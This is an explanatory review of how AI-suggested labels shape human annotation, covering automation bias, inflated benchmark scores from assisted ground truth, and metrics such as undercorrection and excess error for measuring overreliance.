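# Overreliance on AI suggestions in human labelling, and what attention checks can show about it

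## What is AI-assisted labelling, and when does help become overreliance?

In AI-assisted labelling, an AI model proposes a label for an item and a person accepts or corrects it. The items may be texts, images or entries in a table, and the finished labels are used to train or test other models. The practice has spread because language models can now propose labels for almost any material on request. The risk is that the person may adopt the proposal without judging the item, which researchers call overreliance. A label that counts as human is then largely the model's. Many labelling projects include short test questions to check whether people are doing the task, and a good score on them can look like evidence against overreliance. The strength of that evidence depends on what people have to do in a labelling task and on what changes when they see a suggestion.

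### Labelling without suggestions

A labelling task starts with a set of items and a codebook, which lists the permitted labels and defines when each applies. Annotators assign the labels. Some are subject experts, and others are crowdworkers, who take on short paid tasks through online platforms such as Prolific or Amazon Mechanical Turk. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych, 2023) places trained contractors, who have labelling experience but not necessarily subject expertise, between the two.

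In an invented example, a city's transit agency wants to sort passenger messages into complaint, praise, question and other. One message reads: "The bus finally came, forty minutes late, and the driver was lovely about it." Under the codebook, a message that reports any fault in the service is a complaint, even if the writer also thanks somebody. An annotator working from scratch notices both the delay and the praise, remembers the rule and chooses complaint.

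Any annotator can make mistakes, so projects often collect several labels for each item and take a majority vote. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had five crowdworkers label each of 200 excerpts from group conversations in New York about vaccine decisions and community resources during the Covid pandemic, using a codebook of 20 labels under seven themes. A label counted if at least three of the five chose it. If four of the transit agency's five annotators choose complaint and one chooses praise, the message enters the dataset as a complaint. That label becomes the ground truth, the answer the agency treats as correct when it trains or scores a model.

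Usually nobody can look up the true label, so projects report how far their annotators agree. Raw percentages flatter a dataset in which one label dominates, because two people who both say "not a complaint" nearly every time will agree often by luck. Cohen's kappa, a common measure for two annotators, corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of items on which the two annotators agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose two annotators agree on 90 of 100 messages, and each marks 10 of the 100 as complaints. Chance alone would produce 82 agreements, so kappa is 0.08 divided by 0.18, or about 0.44, much lower than the raw agreement of 90%. Klie and colleagues stress that agreement shows a reliable process but does not guarantee correct labels, since annotators can misread an item in the same way.

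Project teams also test annotators directly. An attention check is a question with a known answer that tests whether the annotator is reading. An understanding check is a labelling item with a clear answer, mixed into the task to test whether the annotator can do the task and is doing it. A gold item is one whose correct label the team knows and uses to score annotators.

### From producing a label to reviewing one

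In AI-assisted labelling, the annotator gets the same message and codebook, plus a line beneath the message that reads "Suggested label: praise." The annotator can accept this suggestion, also called a pre-annotation, or change it. An annotator working from scratch has to decide which of the four labels fits, but one reviewing a suggestion can get by with deciding whether praise is acceptable. Praise is not absurd, since the message does contain a compliment. Someone who would have chosen complaint without the suggestion can look for support for praise, find the word "lovely" and move on without considering the delay.

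*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) used a minimal form of this reviewing task. Crowdworkers saw a table from a company report with a greenhouse gas figure attributed to an AI, and had to mark the figure as correct or incorrect. Most real projects constrain the reviewer less. For *The UD-NewsCrawl Treebank* (2025), a collection of grammatically analysed Tagalog news text, a model first tagged parts of speech and dictionary forms, and annotators then validated or corrected the tags. The project left sentence structure to the annotators because existing models made too many errors there. The survey *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (2026) followed a workflow in which language models label first and people confirm or correct. Its reviewers checked every proposed tag on 257 papers and also searched each paper for relevant concerns that the tags had missed. This search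 restores part of the original task, because a reviewer who only inspects the proposals has no occasion to notice what they leave out.

People were confirming proposed labels before language models existed, and the best evidence that this way of asking affects their answers comes from ImageNet, a collection of more than a million images in 1,000 classes that was long the standard test of image recognition. Its creators typed class names into search engines to collect pictures, then asked crowdworkers to select the ones that contained the named object. The crowdworkers never chose among labels and did not know what the other classes were. In *From ImageNet to Image Classification*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2020) asked new annotators the same yes-or-no question about several candidate labels per image. For nearly 40% of the images, annotators accepted another label at least as often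 as the official one. Some of those images contain several objects, but annotators also accepted multiple labels for pictures in which they saw only one. They selected far fewer labels when they had to pick the main object from several candidates at once. The candidates were the official label and the top guesses of ten image-recognition models, but deference to AI is an unlikely explanation because the question only named a class and asked which pictures contained it. The result suggests that people will confirm labels they would not have picked.

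Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, relabelled ImageNet's validation images and judged about 12% of the original labels incorrect. They too gave their annotators model predictions as optional help, and they concede that the predictions may nudge decisions. They had a fair reason for using them. In an earlier case study on difficult images where GPT-4o disagreed with their trained annotators, the annotators adopted the model's answer, or merged it with their own, about half the time. Some of that may be deference, since the annotators reconsidered with the model's answer in view, but probably not all of it, because people do overlook objects in crowded pictures.

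Two psychological tendencies, automation bias and anchoring, could make such help a problem. Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated system's advice over other evidence, including contradictory evidence of one's own. Researchers first studied it in settings such as aircraft cockpits. In the transit case, it would mean accepting "praise" on the assumption that the software applies the codebook correctly. Anchoring is the influence of a first value or option on later judgement, even when the person then thinks about the matter. An annotator who has just read "praise" may be more inclined to read the message as praise, whether the suggestion came from a model or a colleague.

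### Reliance and overreliance

Relying on a suggestion can be reasonable. Suppose the agency's model labels 95 of 100 messages correctly and an annotator working alone labels 90 correctly. If the annotator accepts every suggestion, the labels improve. Annotators have good reason to accept a suggestion when they have checked it and found it right, or when the model is usually reliable and more accurate than they are on the point in question.

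Overreliance is following suggestions when the annotator's own judgement would have done better, or when the task called for that judgement. This is similar to the usual definition, which *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, gives as accepting a system's output when it is incorrect, or delegating a decision when delegation is inappropriate. Beck and colleagues call accepting a wrong suggestion undercorrection, and rejecting a right one overcorrection. All of these terms describe what people do, whatever they feel about the system. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, separate overreliance from trust because saving time or reducing workload can also lead people to rely on a system. For example, an annotator who thinks poorly of the model still overrelies on it if they accept its labels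 just to finish on time.

A good score can hide overreliance. The annotator who accepted all 100 suggestions scored 95, which is better than unaided work, but caught none of the five wrong labels. If that person would have got four of those five right alone, accepting the suggestions introduced four avoidable errors. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) review 22 experiments on AI advice and make the general point that agreeing with an accurate system raises performance, but appropriate reliance requires telling correct advice from incorrect advice and acting on the difference.

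The annotator would have got the fifth wrong label wrong anyway, and the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed differ on whether such cases count as overreliance. An older approach counts every accepted wrong suggestion. A newer one excludes cases in which the person had already reached the same answer, because the agreement may be a coincidence. The newer approach seems to suit labelling better, since the worry is that the suggestion has replaced the annotator's own judgement. But it requires some knowledge of what people would have answered without the suggestion. That can come from the same annotator's first answer or from an unassisted baseline, which is a set of labels for the same items from comparable annotators who saw no suggestions.

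### When the annotator's own reading is the thing wanted

Under the codebook's rule for the transit message, "praise" was wrong. Many tasks have no such rule. If the agency instead asked, "Does this message sound sarcastic to you?", some readers would take "lovely" at face value and others would hear a dry joke about a driver who shrugged off the delay, and neither group would be making an error.

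Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, call labelling prescriptive when annotators are to apply one view set out in guidelines, and descriptive when they are to give their own. They had three groups of 20 annotators mark the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. Agreement, measured with a version of kappa for more than two annotators, was 0.78 in the group with detailed guidelines, 0.20 in the group that answered from personal feeling, and 0.15 in a third group given only a short definition of hate speech. Disagreement in the prescriptive group is a sign that somebody misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines are inadequate, while in the descriptive group it may be the information the researchers set out to collect.

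Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, write the same distinction in the language of measurement theory. Under a shared truth, item j has one correct label, μ_j, and each annotator reports it with some error. Under individual truths, annotator i has a correct label of their own for item j:

μ_ij = μ_j + δ_ij

Here μ_j is the population's common reading of item j, and δ_ij is annotator i's stable departure from it. A suggestion that draws everyone towards one answer may help by removing error if the true answer is the same for all annotators. But if the true answer differs between annotators, the suggestion shrinks the reported δ_ij, which is part of what the labels were meant to record.

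Overreliance therefore has a different meaning in subjective tasks, where there may be no wrong suggestion to accept. An annotator overrelies by reporting the model's reading in place of their own, even if the model's reading is defensible. Ibrahim and colleagues observe that overreliance is harder to detect where no clear benchmark of correctness exists. In the sarcasm question, for example, a single label of "not sarcastic" looks the same whether the annotator formed the view or borrowed it. Real tasks are often partly subjective, because even annotators under strict instructions fall back on personal judgement where the guidelines have gaps.

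### What the label "human-reviewed" is worth

People who test a model on a human-reviewed dataset treat the labels as independent evidence. If annotators chose their labels without the model's help, a match between the model's answer and the ground truth means that the model and the annotators reached the same answer separately. Overreliance removes that independence. Suppose all five transit annotators see the suggestion "praise" and three accept it. The majority vote makes "praise" the ground truth, and when the agency tests the model that made the suggestion, the model gets credit for an answer that unassisted annotators would have marked wrong. Schroeder and colleagues found this kind of score inflation in their own experiment.

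Adding annotators does not fix this. Majority voting works because people tend to make different mistakes. If five annotators choose between two labels and each independently errs on one item in five, the majority errs on about 6% of items. But if all five follow the same wrong suggestion, the majority is always wrong. Beck and colleagues warn that agreement statistics may also overstate quality when several annotators have seen the same pre-annotations. They point to earlier work in which the errors left after pre-annotation were more systematic than those of people labelling alone.

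*More Than Sum of Its Parts* (2026), a study of hate speech that combines text and images, looked for this effect and concluded that model hints had a negligible influence. Annotators who had worked with hints labelled 500 new samples without them, and kappa was 0.57, compared with 0.59 with hints. This is decent evidence that hints did not inflate agreement in that project. It is much weaker evidence that the labels stayed the same, because kappa measures only agreement between annotators, who could agree just as often on different labels. The samples also differed between the two conditions, and the annotators may have carried over habits from the hinted work.

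Some projects are designed to keep annotators' judgements independent of model outputs. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) corrected two benchmarks for translating English into formal logic, and its annotators had no access to the outputs of the models under test. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a multilingual labelling project, annotators saw a model's output only after making their first judgement. Other projects disclose what kind of review took place. For *EHR-Bench* (2026), a Chinese benchmark for recruitment software, experts confirmed or revised labels proposed on the basis of rules and interaction records. The paper states that its three reviewing roles do not amount to three independent annotations of every record, which a reader could easily have assumed from the words "reviewed by three experts" alone.

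According to *The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP* (2026), pre-annotation is useful only if annotators can reject suggestions and someone independently checks the final evaluation set. A reject button meets the first condition. The second takes more work, because someone has to judge at least part of the evaluation set without seeing the model's suggestions.

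## How much do AI suggestions change the labels people give?

Measuring how much suggestions change people's labels requires a baseline of labels made without them, which Schroeder and colleagues collected in their study of community conversations. Crowds that saw a model's suggestions chose about twice as many of the suggested labels as crowds that didn't see them. Some studies of trained annotators and more factual tasks found smaller effects, and one found that suggestions made the labels more accurate.

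### An experiment with and without suggestions

Besides the 200 New York excerpts, the experiment used 200 from Real Talk for Change, a series held in Boston before the city's 2021 mayoral election. The codebook for the Boston excerpts had 41 labels under nine themes, such as housing, safety and education. The excerpts averaged 592 characters, and annotators could tick any number of labels or none.

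The annotators were Prolific crowdworkers in the US or UK who spoke English as a first language and had at least some college education. Each worked in only one condition and labelled about 20 excerpts, with two understanding checks mixed in. In each condition, five people labelled each excerpt. The figures here come from the preprint, which reports 410 annotators, while the abstract of the conference paper by Schroeder and colleagues reports 350.

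A control group saw only the excerpt and the questions. The other groups also saw labels that a model had proposed, in one of three formats:

- a line of text after the excerpt, beginning "Suggested tags:"
- the same line, beginning "Suggested tags from AI:"
- highlighting on the proposed labels among the answer options

The researchers tested all three formats on the New York excerpts with suggestions from GPT-4. They then repeated the plain text format twice, once on the same excerpts with suggestions from Llama 3.1 70B, an open model, and once on the Boston excerpts with GPT-4. The GPT-4 version dates from November 2023 and Llama 3.1 from July 2024, so both are far behind current models. Newer models may suggest more labels that people would have chosen anyway, and the size of the shift may be different with them.

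### How far the labels moved

Schroeder and colleagues measured the shift with an overlap ratio, the share of suggested labels that the crowd also gave:

R = |A ∩ H| / |A|

A is the set of labels the model suggested for an excerpt, H is the set the crowd gave it, and the vertical bars count the labels in a set. Suppose the model suggests "employers", "family and friends", "getting back to normal" and "unmet community needs", and at least three of the five annotators choose each of "family and friends", "getting back to normal" and "stress". Two of the four suggested labels are in the crowd's set, so the ratio is 0.5. "Stress" doesn't affect the ratio because the model didn't suggest it. The study's figure is the average ratio over all excerpts with at least one suggestion. For the control group, the ratio compares the crowd's labels with suggestions that nobody in the group had seen.

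The researchers also varied how many of the five annotators had to choose a label before it counted as the crowd's. The New York results were:

| Annotators required | Overlap with GPT-4, suggestions hidden | Overlap with GPT-4, suggestions shown | Overlap with Llama 3.1, suggestions shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% | 65% |
| 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% | 53% |
| 5 of 5 | 8% | 28–38% | 30% |

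Out of every 100 labels GPT-4 suggested, a majority of unassisted annotators gave 40, while a majority of assisted annotators gave between 81 and 87. Roughly half of the suggestions that the assisted crowds adopted would not have won a majority without assistance. Full consensus was most common, at 38%, with highlighted labels, the most prominent of the three formats. Telling people that the suggestions came from AI did not notably change how helpful they found them. The average rating across conditions was 1.24 on a scale from 0 (not helpful or accurate) to 2 (helpful and accurate overall).

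Some of the shift may be improvement. With 20 labels to consider for each excerpt, an unassisted annotator can easily overlook one that applies, and a suggestion may remind them of it. The experiment does not show how often this happened, because it compared the assisted labels with those of the unassisted crowd, not with an expert's. But the suggestions did change the outcome on a large scale, even though five people reviewed each excerpt.

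The researchers found no time savings from suggestions, though they had expected some. Annotators spent an average of 54 seconds per New York excerpt without suggestions, 66 to 79 seconds with GPT-4's and 91 seconds with Llama's. The groups with suggestions also answered a question about the suggestions' quality, so their longer times do not show that suggestions slow people down.

In the New York task, all the assisted groups rated their understanding of the task and their confidence in their answers higher than the control group did, by small to medium amounts. They also felt better able to explain the community's needs. The suggestions may have taught them how to apply the codebook, but people could equally have been reassured by seeing their answers already on the screen. The understanding checks do not distinguish between these explanations, because failure rates did not differ significantly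 between conditions.

### How assisted labels inflate a model's score

The usual score for a model tested against ground truth is F1, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of the model's uses of a label that the ground truth confirms. Recall is the share of the label's appearances in the ground truth that the model found.

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If a model marks ten excerpts as mentioning employers, the ground truth marks eight, and four are on both lists, precision is 0.40, recall is 0.50 and F1 is about 0.44. A perfect match scores 1. Schroeder and colleagues used a weighted variant of F1 and averaged it over the 20 New York labels. They scored GPT-4 twice:

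1. GPT-4 labelled the 200 excerpts once, and these labels stayed fixed.
2. Five people labelled each excerpt without seeing GPT-4's labels, and their majority votes became the first ground truth. Against it, GPT-4 scored .47.
3. Five other people labelled each excerpt with GPT-4's labels listed beneath it, and their majority votes became the second ground truth.
4. Against the second ground truth, the same GPT-4 labels scored .79.

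GPT-4's work had not improved, but it scored higher against the second answer key because the people who set that key had read GPT-4's answers first and adopted many of them. Llama's score rose in the same way, from .44 to .79, when the answer key came from people who had seen Llama's suggestions.

A team that collected only the assisted labels would report that the model scored .79 against "human-reviewed ground truth", and could not tell from its data that unassisted people agreed with the model far less.

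The inflation varied by label. For "discussion of post-pandemic future", where GPT-4 and the unassisted crowd already agreed well, the score stayed at .81. For "health education and support", a label for community health educators' influence on people's decisions, it rose from .20 to .76. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that the low starting score may mean GPT-4 understood the label differently from the crowd. If so, the assisted annotators adopted GPT-4's interpretation of the label along with its answers, and the finished dataset measures something different from what unassisted people would have measured under the same label.

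GPT-4 and Llama also agreed with each other more than with people. Llama scored .62 against GPT-4's labels, well above either model's score against labels from crowd workers who had no AI help. Labels that people reviewed with one model's help could therefore inflate other models' scores too.

### A changed research finding

Researchers also count labels to learn what people said, and here the suggestions changed those counts. One New York label, "basing decisions on data", applies when speakers mention weighing data, research or evidence when deciding whether to get vaccinated. The unassisted crowd gave it to 4 of the 200 excerpts, fewer than either of the codebook's other two intrinsic motivations, "getting back to normal" (16) and "not wanting to get the virus" (21). When annotators saw GPT-4's suggestions as text, the count rose to 19, and the label tied with "getting back to normal"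 for second place among the three.

A health department planning its next vaccination campaign might read the count of 4 as a sign that evidence had swayed few people, and the count of 19 as a reason to publish more of it, even though the speakers had said the same things in both cases. The unassisted crowd may have missed some real mentions of data, so the true number could lie between 4 and 19. An analyst who had only the assisted labels would not know there was a discrepancy to investigate.

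Francis, Leuzinger and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT, why can't anyone afford a house?*, found a similar change in the labelling of social media comments on the housing market. Annotators first worked on their own, labelling comments for the writer's level of concern and the factors affecting affordability. The same people later corrected labels proposed by a language model. In this second round they agreed with each other much more, and how often each label appeared and which labels appeared together also changed significantly. The model's own labels showed no similar shift, which is evidence against the change being due to different comments in the second round.

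### Experts and more factual tasks

An early test gave little support to the idea that specialists would hold to their own readings more than crowdworkers, who have little background in the material and no stake in how a dataset turns out. In *The LLM Effect*, Choi, Akter and colleagues (2024) asked four international policy experts to assign topics to the paragraphs of long interviews about AI policy in India. Each expert labelled one transcript alone and another with suggestions from a January 2024 version of GPT-4. Two experts labelled each of the four transcripts, one with suggestions and one without.

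The experts' agreement with GPT-4, measured by kappa, averaged .44 without suggestions and .72 with them. It was higher with suggestions on every transcript, by 9 to 48 points. GPT-4's measured precision rose from 44% to 71% and its recall from 58% to 80% when assisted labels served as the answer key, but this comparison has the same circularity as in the crowdworker experiment. The exact sizes of these effects are uncertain because there were four participants and different people labelled the two versions of each transcript. Average labelling speed rose from 96 to 225 words a minute with suggestions, excluding one expert whose work was interrupted.

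An earlier stage of the same study suggests that a proposed list can also narrow what people look for. Before assigning any topics, the experts had to decide which topics the interviews contained. Two of them started from 22 topics generated by GPT-4 and mostly grouped or deleted entries until they had 12. The other two started without a list and ended with 27. All four then agreed on a final list of 20, including five topics that GPT-4 had missed entirely. One was policing and surveillance, which the experts defended firmly even though it took up only a small part of the interviews.

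Results are better when the answer is mostly a matter of fact. In *Large Language Models Are Effective Human Annotation Assistants*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) gave suggestions from GPT-4o-mini, a small model released in July 2024, to trained coders of the Global Terrorism Database, a record of attacks that social scientists use. The coders extracted nine details, such as the country, the type of weapon and the number of people killed, from 212 sets of news reports about possible attacks. The suggestions cut the time by 25%, and the coders used about 60% of them.

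Coders adopted 60% of the model's suggestions, but coders who had not seen the model's answers agreed with them about 55% of the time, so most of the adopted suggestions were probably answers the coders would have given anyway. The comparison is rough, because the 55% counts only answers with practically the same wording. Coders were also more selective about some details than others, accepting the suggested country 92% of the time but the suggested location only 40%. For location, the instructions were vague and the model tended to name a broad region instead of a village.

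The coders had more reason to reject suggestions than a crowdworker would have had. All held at least a master's degree and knew the database's rules, which count an assassination with explosives as an assassination, not a bombing. The model did not have the codebook and often got such cases wrong. Gu and colleagues still acknowledge that people may rely too heavily on the model's answers. An adoption rate cannot rule this out because it counts right and wrong suggestions together.

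The most favourable result comes from *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (2021). Beck, Lee and colleagues had 21 social science students label German tweets by their attitude to pandemic measures, as "unrelated", "comment", "support" or "refute". Seven students worked without suggestions. Another seven received suggestions from a version of BERT, an older language model that is small by today's standards, trained on 200 tweets that experts had labelled. The last seven received suggestions from a version that also learned from their own labels as they worked.

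The researchers measured accuracy on the 60 expert-labelled tweets in each student's batch. Students without suggestions matched the experts on 71% of these tweets, those with fixed suggestions on 91%, and those with updated suggestions on 83%. The students did not simply click through the suggestions. They accepted around 70% of them, and the rate stayed level from the first round to the second. Students with fixed suggestions changed "comment" to "unrelated" 99 times, often on tweets that contained a word like "measures" but had nothing to do with government policy. The researchers excluded one student who accepted nearly every suggestion and spent less than a second per tweet.

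This is evidence that untrained people can keep judging for themselves, but the accuracy figures make the method look better than it is. The fixed suggestions were right on 97% of the 60 test tweets, so a student who accepted every one would have beaten the group's average. Those tweets came from the 200 that the researchers had used to train the model. On expert-labelled tweets held back from training, the model was right only 68% of the time. The results therefore show that very good suggestions help, but not how many wrong suggestions students accepted on the other 140 tweets in each batch, where the suggestions were probably much worse.

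Suggestions can even widen the range of labels people give. Belcavello, Matos and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Impact of LLM-Assisted Annotation in a Perspectivized Setting*, studied the labelling of "frames", the background situations that words bring to mind. "Buy" and "sell", for example, present the same transaction from different sides. Five annotators with some experience of the method first labelled sentences from Brazilian television news from scratch, and later corrected a program's labels on other sentences. The corrected labels covered the text about as fully as the purely human ones and included a greater variety of frames. Belcavello and colleagues compare this with a 2009 study by Rehbein and colleagues, in which annotators made the same kinds of frame-labelling errors with and without labels supplied in advance.

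Belcavello and colleagues measured variety as the number of different frames in a document, not as disagreement between annotators, who each worked on a separate share of the sentences. Their finding is compatible with the convergence that Francis and colleagues observed, because a program can add frames that nobody had thought of and still pull everyone who sees its output towards the same reading.

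### Why agreement is weak evidence when everyone saw the same suggestion

Agreement between annotators rose in nearly all the studies that measured it, including the favourable ones. A simplified calculation shows how copying alone can produce such a rise. Suppose each annotator copies the suggestion with probability c and otherwise judges the item alone. Two annotators will then give the same label with probability

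c² + 2c(1 − c)m + (1 − c)²p

Here p is the chance that two people judging alone agree, and m is the chance that a person judging alone picks the suggested label. The first term covers items that both annotators copy, the second covers items that only one of them copies, and the third covers items that both judge for themselves. If p and m are both 60%, agreement is 60% when nobody copies, 70% when each person copies half the time, and about 86% when each copies 80% of the time. Copying raises agreement whether the suggestions are right or wrong.

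Akter, Hunter and colleagues (2025), in *Costs and Benefits of AI-Enabled Topic Modeling in P-20 Research*, observed what looks like this pattern. They adapted the policy experts' experiment for six analysts, who assigned topics to American schools' improvement plans. Average kappa between analysts was .57 when they worked alone and .71 when they saw a model's suggestions. Their agreement with the model also rose, from 55% to 73%. Akter and colleagues suggest that the analysts had aligned with the suggestions rather than independently with each other. All six did the unassisted plans first, so practice may explain part of the rise in agreement between analysts, but practice alone would not obviously increase their agreement with the model.

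A team that sees kappa rise after adding suggestions can't tell from that alone whether the labels got better. In the German study, kappa rose from .48 to .78 with the fixed suggestions, and the experts' labels showed that accuracy rose too. Consensus also rose in the New York experiment, but there was no expert key to check whether people had converged on better answers. Schroeder and colleagues argue that a researcher who treats agreement between assisted annotators as a sign of reliability has to be confident that the model's reading is more correct than people's own. This is hard to establish on subjective tasks.

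The extra agreement may sometimes be harmless. In *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?*, by Gutiérrez, Gutiérrez-García and Blanco-Murillo, 18 volunteers marked where events began and ended in videos and labelled each segment as normal or abnormal. Suggested segments cut the average time by 23% and made the volunteers more consistent with each other. Their labels matched a human consensus about equally well with and without suggestions, and the researchers concluded that the suggestions had mainly standardised where people placed the boundaries. If two volunteers agree that a fight takes place but mark its start three seconds apart, little is lost when both adopt the model's starting point.

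The consensus is a weak point in this comparison, however. According to the paper's earlier version, *An Evaluation of Hybrid Annotation Workflows on High-Ambiguity Spatiotemporal Video Footage* (2025), six people annotated each video, three of them with suggestions, and the consensus was the majority label of all six. Any influence the model had on the assisted annotators would also have shifted the consensus, hiding part of the effect. A stricter test would have compared both groups with a consensus of only unassisted annotators.

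## How is overreliance measured directly?

Comparing annotators who see suggestions with those who don't shows how far the suggestions change people's labels, but the changes can make the labels better or worse. To identify overreliance, researchers need to know how people label items when the suggestion is wrong, and how they would have labelled the same items without it.

### Why acceptance and accuracy are not enough

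The easiest thing to count is how often people end up with the suggested answer. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023), a study of how people's view of their own competence affects their reliance on AI, calls this the agreement fraction:

agreement fraction = decisions that match the suggestion / all decisions

The agreement fraction is the share of items on which an annotator's label matches the AI's suggestion. Raees and Papangelis found it in 8 of the 22 experiments they reviewed, and point out that it does not separate agreement with right advice from agreement with wrong advice. A careful annotator would agree with 92% of the suggestions from a model that is right 92% of the time, so a high fraction alone does not show overreliance.

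Comparing the acceptance rate with the model's accuracy helps a little. If 85 of 100 suggestions are right and annotators accept 92, they must have accepted at least seven wrong ones. If they also rejected some right ones, they accepted more than seven wrong ones. If the two rates are equal, annotators could have caught every error or missed most of them.

Desmond, Ashktorab and colleagues (2021), in *Increasing the Speed and Accuracy of Data Labeling*, compared how often workers chose a model's top label with how often that label was right. They asked 54 crowdworkers to sort 79 customer messages to a phone company into 21 categories, such as "Network Complaints". One group worked alone. The other two saw a model's five most likely labels, ranked by confidence, and could open the full list. The weaker model's top label was right 44% of the time, and workers chose it 45% of the time. For the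 stronger model, the figures were 59% and 64%. The researchers took this as a sign that workers were judging for themselves, and concluded that the workers did not overrely on the models.

Their breakdown of the errors is less reassuring. When the top label was wrong, workers chose it 11% of the time with the weaker model and 26% of the time with the stronger one. This may be why the stronger model did not produce better labels. Accuracy was 79% with the weaker model and 78% with the stronger, compared with 72% for the group that worked alone. Some people would have chosen the same wrong labels without suggestions, so the 26% is not an exact measure of overreliance. The unassisted group labelled the same messages, so its rate of choosing those labels would show how much of the 26% is due to the suggestions.

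Total accuracy can mislead too. In *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (2025), Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues describe a hypothetical series of yes-or-no decisions in which the AI is right 70% of the time. People who cannot tell good advice from bad follow half of it and get 50% of the decisions right. Two changes to the interface each raise their accuracy to 60%. After one change, people follow only 30% of the advice, all of it correct. After the other, they follow 90%, including every wrong recommendation. Reporting only accuracy would make the two changes look equally good.

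### Counting errors where the suggestion is wrong

A direct measure starts with gold items, which experts should have labelled without seeing the suggestions. The research team can then divide the suggestions into right and wrong ones and count what annotators did with each kind. Beck and colleagues use three formulas:

accuracy = (right suggestions accepted + wrong suggestions rejected) / all suggestions

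undercorrection = wrong suggestions accepted / all wrong suggestions

overcorrection = right suggestions rejected / all right suggestions

These formulas suit tasks in which the annotator only judges whether the suggestion is right. If the annotator also chooses a replacement, they may reject a wrong suggestion and still choose a wrong label, so accuracy has to be the share of final labels that are right.

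Undercorrection includes errors that people would have made anyway, and there may be many of these, because items that are hard for a model are often hard for people. In a fact-checking task, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues found in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) that a majority vote of unassisted people was right on 81% of all statements but only 71% of those on which the AI was least confident. A stricter measure therefore subtracts the errors that people make without help:

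excess error = error rate on wrong suggestions with assistance − error rate on the same items without assistance

Suppose the transit agency asks a yes-or-no question about each of 100 messages: is this a complaint? The model's suggestion is wrong on 15 of them. One group of annotators works alone and a comparable group sees the suggestions. On average, they get this many labels right:

| | Suggestion right (85 items) | Suggestion wrong (15 items) | All 100 items |
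|---|---|---|---|
| Unassisted | 68 | 10 | 78 |
| Assisted | 81 | 4 | 85 |

Accuracy rises from 78% to 85%, so the agency may well conclude that the suggestions helped. Overall they did. But errors on the 15 items with wrong suggestions rose from 5 to 11. Each measure picks out a different part of this result:

- **Acceptance** is 92%, because people accepted 81 right suggestions and 11 wrong ones. This is only the rate at which they went along with the model.
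- **Accuracy** is 85%. It describes the finished labels, but it nets a gain of 13 right labels against a loss of 6.
- **Overcorrection** is 4 out of 85, or about 5%. This is the share of good suggestions that people threw away.
- **Undercorrection** is 11 out of 15, or 73%. This is the share of the model's mistakes that survived the review.
- **Excess error** is 73% minus 33%, or 40 percentage points. This is the extra harm on those items once the errors people make alone are taken out.

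The agency could also have reached 85% accuracy by publishing the model's suggestions without review, because the annotators caught four of the model's mistakes but introduced four of their own. Accuracy and undercorrection matter most for judging whether the dataset is fit for use, while excess error is more relevant to whether annotators still exercised their own judgement.

Excess error is a net figure, so it can understate the number of labels lost to overreliance if a strange suggestion prompts some people to look harder and get an item right that they would otherwise have missed. The subtraction also works only if the two groups are comparable, so researchers assign people to them at random.

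Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, made this kind of comparison with 66 law students. The students reviewed debt collection cases in which the defendant had not responded and decided whether each case met seven legal requirements. Half of the reviews came from students who worked alone, and half from students who saw an AI recommendation on each requirement, with quotations from the case files. Students with recommendations were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and took 26% less time.

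The researchers then looked only at the questions where the AI's recommendation was wrong, and compared how often the assisted and unassisted students answered them correctly. The assisted students corrected most of the AI's mistakes, but they generally did slightly worse on these questions than the students who worked alone. This is a milder version of the pattern in the transit example. Good recommendations improved more answers than bad ones spoiled, so the help was worthwhile despite some overreliance.

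These figures are based on few cases. The AI was right on 87% to 98% of the 204 reviews, depending on the requirement, so it made roughly 4 to 27 wrong recommendations for each requirement. Any project with a good model has the same problem. If a model is right 95% of the time, experts have to label about 1,000 items to find 50 wrong suggestions.

### Asking the same person twice

An unassisted group shows what comparable people would have done, but not what a particular annotator would have done. To find that out, researchers can ask the same person twice:

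1. The annotator labels the item alone.
2. The annotator sees the suggestion.
3. The annotator keeps the first label or changes it.

This design comes from research on how people use advice from other people. Raees and Papangelis found it, or a version with more steps, in 20 of their 22 experiments.

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, defined two ratios for it. They leave out every item on which the first answer already matches the suggestion, because a person who then keeps that answer could be relying on either. Two kinds of disagreement remain in which somebody is right:

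relative AI reliance = wrong first answers changed to match a right suggestion / all wrong first answers that met a right suggestion

relative self-reliance = right first answers kept despite a wrong suggestion / all right first answers that met a wrong suggestion

Both ratios would be 1 for a person who always told good suggestions from bad ones. Overreliance shows up as low relative self-reliance.

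Suppose a single annotator had produced both rows of the transit table, first alone and then with suggestions, and never changed an answer that matched the suggestion. Working alone, the annotator got 17 items wrong that the model got right, and later adopted the suggestion on 13 of them. Relative AI reliance is therefore 13/17, or 76%. The annotator also got 10 items right that the model got wrong, but kept only 4 of those answers after seeing the suggestions, so relative self-reliance is 4/10, or 40%.

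A simpler measure from *Knowing About Knowing* is the switch fraction, the share of disagreements in which the person switches to the suggested answer. Here it is 19 out of 27, or 70%. The annotator would have done far better by adopting all 17 right suggestions and only 2 of the wrong ones, but the switch fraction would still have been 70%.

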